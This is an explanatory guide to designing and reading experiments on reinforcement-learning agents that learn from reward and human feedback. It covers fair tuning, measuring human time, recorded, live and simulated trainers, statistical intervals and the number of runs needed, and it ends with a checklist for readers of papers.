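A method that combines reward and feedback should be compared with the same agent learning from reward alone and with an agent learning from feedback alone. If the combined agent doesn't beat the feedback-only agent, the reward may have added nothing, and if it doesn't beat the reward-only agent, the feedback may have added nothing. Patterson and colleagues also recommend reference points such as an agent that moves at random, because two methods can differ clearly while both perform badly.

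Researchers usually know their own method best and tune it most carefully, which can lead to unfair comparisons. Patterson and colleagues demonstrate this with Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. A standard DQN with settings from another task looked much worse than a supposedly new algorithm, but improved greatly once they tuned it for this game.

Trying more settings also raises a method's best score by chance. Suppose the combination weight β has no effect, and scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 10 points. A designer tries six values of β, with five runs each, and reports the best five-run average. On average, this will be about 5.7 points above the true score, so a method no better than the baseline would appear to beat it by that much if the baseline had only one setting.

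The designer should test the same number of settings for every method. If they test six values for a method with one parameter, they could test three values of one parameter and two of the other for a method with two. They should then rerun the chosen settings with new *seeds*, the numbers that start a program's random number generator, and report only the results of the new runs.

Tuning β with live trainers takes a lot of their time, since they would have to train a new agent for every value. Knox and Stone avoided this by choosing the weights from runs with recorded feedback. If the methods being compared can't be tuned equally, Patterson and colleagues suggest deliberately putting one's own method at a disadvantage. If it still wins, the result is more convincing, although the size of its advantage remains uncertain.

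### Measuring reward and human time

Cumulative reward over the whole run measures how well the agent did while learning, and average reward over the last episodes measures how well it plays at the end. A study needs both, because human feedback often improves cumulative reward more than final performance. An experiment that stops while the learning curves are still rising has mainly measured early learning.

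Patterson and colleagues prefer to give every agent the same number of steps rather than the same number of episodes. After one episode each, an agent that took 9,999 steps has had far more experience than one that finished in 100.

A limit on episode length can hide a trainer's benefit. In Mountain Car, where the agent loses a point at each step, an untrained agent can take a few thousand steps to finish its first episode. A popular version stops every episode after 200 steps, so no episode can score below −200. Under this limit, a trainer who gets the car up the hill on the first attempt seems to improve the score by much less.

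The score should normally include the episodes in which the person trained the agent. Suppose a Mountain Car agent averages −200 over 30 episodes with a trainer and −105 over the next 500 without one, while an agent that never had a trainer averages −112 over all 530. The trained agent leads by 7 points if the training episodes are left out, but including them lowers its average to −110.4 and its lead to 1.6.

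Knox and Stone left the training episodes out of their scores when they used a finished feedback model, but counted them when the trainer worked live. Leaving them out is reasonable if training uses few resources compared with the real task, for instance when the agent trains in a simulator first. However, scores from the two kinds of experiment are not comparable.

A study should measure human time separately, because a reward curve does not show how long someone spent watching. The most useful figures are the minutes a person had to be present and the number of inputs they gave. If the person can take over the controls, the study should also report how well the agent does alone. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, the December 2025 robot study that introduced SiLRI, counted a training episode as successful only if the robot finished it without help.

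### Recorded, live and simulated trainers

Researchers can reuse one recording of a trainer for any number of runs. Knox and Stone used recorded trainers to run each technique at least 40 times in Mountain Car. Running four techniques 40 times each with live trainers, using one trainer and one value of β per technique, would have taken 160 sessions of about 8 minutes, or about 21 hours in total.

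A recorded trainer cannot react to the agent. The virtual dog experiment suggests that a different agent would probably have prompted different feedback. A recording also cannot show whether a method is easy to teach. Knox and Stone note that control sharing can switch abruptly between two policies, producing erratic behaviour that a live trainer would find hard to judge.

Live training tests how the person and the agent affect each other, but each session produces only one run, which limited Knox and Stone to three runs per condition.

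With a simulated teacher, researchers can change one property at a time. Bignold and colleagues could set their simulated users' accuracy, availability and level of knowledge, and repeat the test quickly. But Arzate Cruz and Igarashi point out that results with simulated teachers can differ from those with people, and in small Pac-Man, volunteers did better than the simulated teacher.

| Design | Runs available | What it can show | What it cannot show |
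|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded trainer | Many from one session | How different techniques use the same feedback | How the trainer would have reacted to each agent |
| Live trainer | One per session | How well a person and a method work together | Small differences, unless many people take part |
| Simulated teacher | As many as the computer allows | The effect of accuracy, amount or timing alone | Whether real people would give such input |

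The designs work well in sequence. Researchers can use simulated teachers to rule out methods that fail even under good conditions, recordings to help choose the settings, and live trainers to test the one or two methods that remain. The task also has to become more realistic as testing proceeds. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi report that reward shaping was effective and easy to use in a grid world, but ineffective in a version of Super Mario, even with expert users.

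### A thousand games between two networks

Kalles's board game shows why the designer has to decide what counts as one independent trial. In his main comparison, the white network with human games from the start won 715 of 1,000 games, and the one that began with self-play won 530. For a share p of n games, an approximate 95 percent interval is

p ± 1.96 × √[ p(1 − p) / n ]

This gives intervals of about 69 to 74 percent for the first network and 50 to 56 percent for the second. They are narrow because they describe only these two networks, and another million games would narrow them further.

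Newly trained networks might do very differently. When Kalles trained new pairs with shorter stages of self-play, the white networks won only 426 and 109 games in the same two matches, though the shorter stages may have caused some of the change. His twelve matches also used only eight networks, each playing three times, so one unusually strong or weak network would have affected three results.

To compare the training methods, Kalles would have had to train many separate pairs and treat each comparison between two pairs as one result. Suppose he had repeated the whole experiment five times, with 2,000 games in each comparison, and the pairs with human games from the start had won 59, 66, 48, 71 and 51 percent, an average of 59 percent. Treating all 10,000 games as independent gives an interval of 58 to 60 percent, but using the five results gives 47 to 71 percent, which leaves open whether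 human games from the start help at all. With twenty repetitions and the same spread, the interval would narrow to about 54 to 64 percent, but those repetitions would require 2,000 games against a person.

A robot trained with SiLRI hung the decorative knot in all 15 test trials. The *Wilson interval* for its success rate, which suits proportions near 0 or 100 percent, runs from 80 to 100 percent. This range applies only to the policy the researchers tested, and another training run could produce a better or worse one.

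### Ten people with five runs each

Suppose ten people each train five agents. This makes 50 runs, but a good trainer will probably do well in all five, so the runs are not independent. (Yu and colleagues' volunteers followed this design in Pac-Man.)

Let the gain from training vary between people with a standard deviation of 8 points, and between runs by the same person with a standard deviation of 6. The uncertainty in the average gain is

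standard error = √( 8²/10 + 6²/50 ) = 2.7 points

Treating the 50 runs as independent would give a standard error of √(100/50) = 1.4 points, about half the correct figure, because the runs provide only as much information as about 14 independent ones. If the average gain were 5 points, the mistaken 95 percent interval would be roughly 2 to 8 points. The correct interval would be −1 to 11, which includes zero.

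A simple way to avoid the error is to average each person's runs and analyse the ten averages. Coroiu and colleagues used statistical models to separate how much people differ from each other from how much one person's answers vary.

Adding people would reduce the standard error more than adding runs per person. With 20 runs each, it would fall only from 2.7 to 2.6 points, whereas with 20 people doing five runs each, it would fall to 1.9.

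### Practice, fatigue and expert trainers

Over repeated sessions, people get better at training agents, but they also get tired. If practice adds 5 points to a person's second session and the new method always comes second, the method seems 5 points better than it is. With two methods, the usual remedy is to have half the people start with each. With six, the number of people must be a multiple of six for each method to appear equally often in each position.

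Balancing the order does not help if one method teaches habits that affect the next. Someone who has learned that TAMER responds badly to a single mild "good" may give stronger praise to every later agent. Giving each person only one method avoids this problem, as Coroiu and colleagues did when they randomly assigned people to be asked for feedback or to volunteer it. However, with the spreads in the example above and one run per method, this design needs about 5.6 times as many people to measure a difference with the same precision, assuming that a good trainer is equally good with both methods.

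Short sessions limit fatigue, and recording their order lets researchers check for fatigue and learning effects. Such checks seem uncommon. Coroiu and colleagues reviewed 20 studies of human-robot collaboration, and only four accounted for user experience or learning effects. Ten of the studies had fewer than 25 participants.

Trainers who helped write the paper know what kind of feedback the algorithm expects, as the trainers of COACH did, and they may try harder with the method they want to succeed. Their results show what an expert can achieve with the method. To find out how well it works for other people, researchers need trainers from outside the team who, where possible, do not know which method they are using.

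### Can simulated people predict which method will win?

If simulated people put methods in the same order as real people, researchers could do most of their comparisons without volunteers. Teegavarapu and colleagues tested this with the six methods that four people had supervised on two simulated tasks in the Q-OIL study. They ranked the methods by final success rate, then repeated the experiment with three models of when a person takes over:

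- The *progress model* usually steps in when the robot has made too little progress over the last few steps.
- The *action model* steps in when the robot's current action looks poor.
- The *random model* steps in at random moments, as often as people did.

They also tested how well each model predicted real takeovers in data held back for the purpose:

| Model | Share of predicted takeovers that happened | Share of real takeovers predicted |
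|---|---|---|
| Progress | 17.5% | 60.6% |
| Action | 11.4% | 44.9% |
| Random | 8.4% | 8.4% |

The progress model produced the same ranking of all six methods as the real people did, a rank correlation of 1.0. The rankings from the other two models matched less closely. HIL-SERL, which stores takeovers with other experience, did better with random takeovers and worse with the action model. HG-DAgger, which imitates corrections, had an advantage with the action model. Choosing a different simulated person could therefore change a researcher's conclusion about these methods.

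Six methods can be ranked in 720 ways, so a perfect match between unrelated rankings is very unlikely. But the human ranking is based on only eight runs per method, all from the same four people. HIL-SERL and RLIF both failed to learn in the time allowed, so chance may have decided which of them ranked higher. Swapping two neighbouring methods would lower the correlation from 1.0 to 0.94. The ranking also doesn't show how far apart the methods were.

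The progress model had other advantages that a new task might not offer. Teegavarapu and colleagues fitted it to takeovers on three tasks, including the two in the comparison. It also measures progress using value estimates from an agent that has already learned the task, and no such agent exists for a new task. Most of the takeovers it predicts do not happen, so it is a poor guide to what a person will do at a given moment, even if it ranks methods well. The result supports using the progress model for early screening, but researchers should repeat the test with more people and on unfamiliar tasks before the model replaces human trials.

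### Written rules for human operators

Telling people when to give input can also make it more repeatable. The SiLRI study did this with a written operating procedure, which includes rules about early demonstrations, holding back and repeated failures. Under another rule, if the robot goes badly wrong twice in the same place, the operator should step in as soon as the error begins in the next episode.

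The researchers wrote the procedure partly to make the comparison fair. Without common rules, an operator could help one method at better moments than another, and this timing mattered especially for HIL-SERL and ConRFT, a method for improving pretrained robot models. The same person also operated the robot for every method on a given task, so differences in operator skill could not explain the results. Other laboratories can also follow the written rules.

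The procedure also doesn't show how each method copes with people who step in whenever they like, and its single set of rules may suit some methods better than others. The share of time under human control partly reflects those rules, so it is a weaker measure of how much help the robot needed. With only one operator, practice could also favour the methods tested later.

The procedure also affects the learning curves, because the three to five opening demonstrations cannot count as unassisted successes. Each point on a curve averages ten episodes, so the demonstrations can lower the curve as late as the fourteenth episode.

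The rules still require the operator to judge what counts as a severe error. A log of every departure from the rules would help readers judge whether the operator treated the methods alike. A second experiment in which people intervene freely would show how much the results depend on the procedure.

### How many runs are enough

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a recent guide to the field, calls a result from one seed "an anecdote". Patterson and colleagues consider five runs too few for strong claims in almost all cases, and warn that even 30 can be too few. The number depends on how much the results vary and how small a difference matters. For a standard test with a 5 percent false-positive rate and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference, each method needs about

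n = 15.7 × (standard deviation / difference)²

*What Broke & Why* (2026), which concerns reinforcement learning applied to already trained models, gives the number of runs needed to detect a gain when the standard deviation between runs is about 5 percentage points: 16 per method for a gain of 5 points, 44 for 3 points and about 99 for 2 points. Halving the gain quadruples the number of runs needed. Abouelazm and colleagues' driving experiments had three runs per method and a standard deviation as high as 9 points. With that much variation, detecting a 5-point gain would take about 51 runs per method.

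When results follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution, the 95 percent interval for an average is the average plus or minus t × s/√n, where s is the standard deviation between runs. The multiplier t is large when there are few runs:

| Runs | Multiplier t | Half-width of the interval, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.7 | 9.0 |
| 3 | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| 30 | 2.0 | 0.4 |

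For *CRAX*, a set of simulated safety tasks, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) chose ten seeds after finding that intervals narrowed quickly up to five seeds and slowly after that. This is a sensible compromise, but ten runs may still be too few to detect the difference of interest. The table also shows that error bars can be misleading when they show only the *standard error*, s/√n. With three runs, the 95 percent interval is more than four times as wide.

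The distribution of learning results across runs is often far from bell-shaped. Patterson and colleagues describe a DQN that failed badly in about 5 percent of runs on a simple navigation task. Ten runs have a 60 percent chance of including no failures, which would make the method look better and more consistent than it is. With 30 runs, the chance is still about one in five.

For such results, Patterson and colleagues recommend *bootstrap intervals* as the default. The computer draws n results at random from the n original ones, allowing repeats, and calculates their average. It repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 95 percent of the averages form the interval. The method makes few assumptions about the distribution, but it cannot represent a failure that is absent from the original results.

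Another option is the *interquartile mean*, the average after dropping the best and worst quarter of the runs. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the 2021 study of Atari agents behind it. In that study, comparing averages from five runs per game produced a false improvement more than half the time, and several published gains disappeared once the researchers allowed for uncertainty. The interquartile mean works well across many games of very different difficulty, but in a single task with human trainers, it could discard the runs of the people the method failed to help.

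Pairing runs can make a comparison more precise without adding more runs. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) ran its methods on the same 50 seeds, calculated the difference between them for each seed, and computed a bootstrap interval for the average difference. With human trainers, the natural way to pair runs is to have the same person use both methods on the same sequence of starting positions.

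The study also reported how likely a newly trained agent was to succeed. This probability matters to someone with one robot to train, because an average over many runs can hide a substantial risk of failure. When all 50 agents succeeded, the interval for the probability was 93 to 100 percent. If only three agents had been trained and all three had succeeded, it would have been 44 to 100 percent.

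Comparing more methods produces more false alarms. Six methods form 15 pairs. If none of the methods differed and the comparisons were independent, there would be a 54 percent chance that at least one comparison looked significant at the usual 5 percent threshold. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. Comparing the other five methods only with a baseline chosen in advance allows a threshold of 1 percent, instead of 0.33 percent for all 15 pairs.

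### A checklist for reading a paper

- **Question:** Did the researchers choose the main comparison and measure before they saw the results?
- **Baselines:** Does the combined method beat both reward alone and feedback alone?
- **Tuning:** Did every method get the same number of settings, and do the reported results come from new runs?
- **Reward:** Does the score include the episodes in which people trained the agent, and did all agents get the same number of steps?
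- **Human effort:** How many minutes did people spend, and how well does the agent do without them?
- **Trainers:** Were they recorded, live or simulated, and did any of them help design the method?
- **Independent trials:** How many separately trained agents and how many different people took part? Test games and repeated runs by one person do not add to either number.
- **Order:** Could practice or fatigue have favoured one method?
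- **Instructions:** What did the researchers tell people about when to help, and did people follow those rules?
- **Uncertainty:** Do the error bars show standard deviations, standard errors or 95 percent intervals, and does the paper report failed runs?
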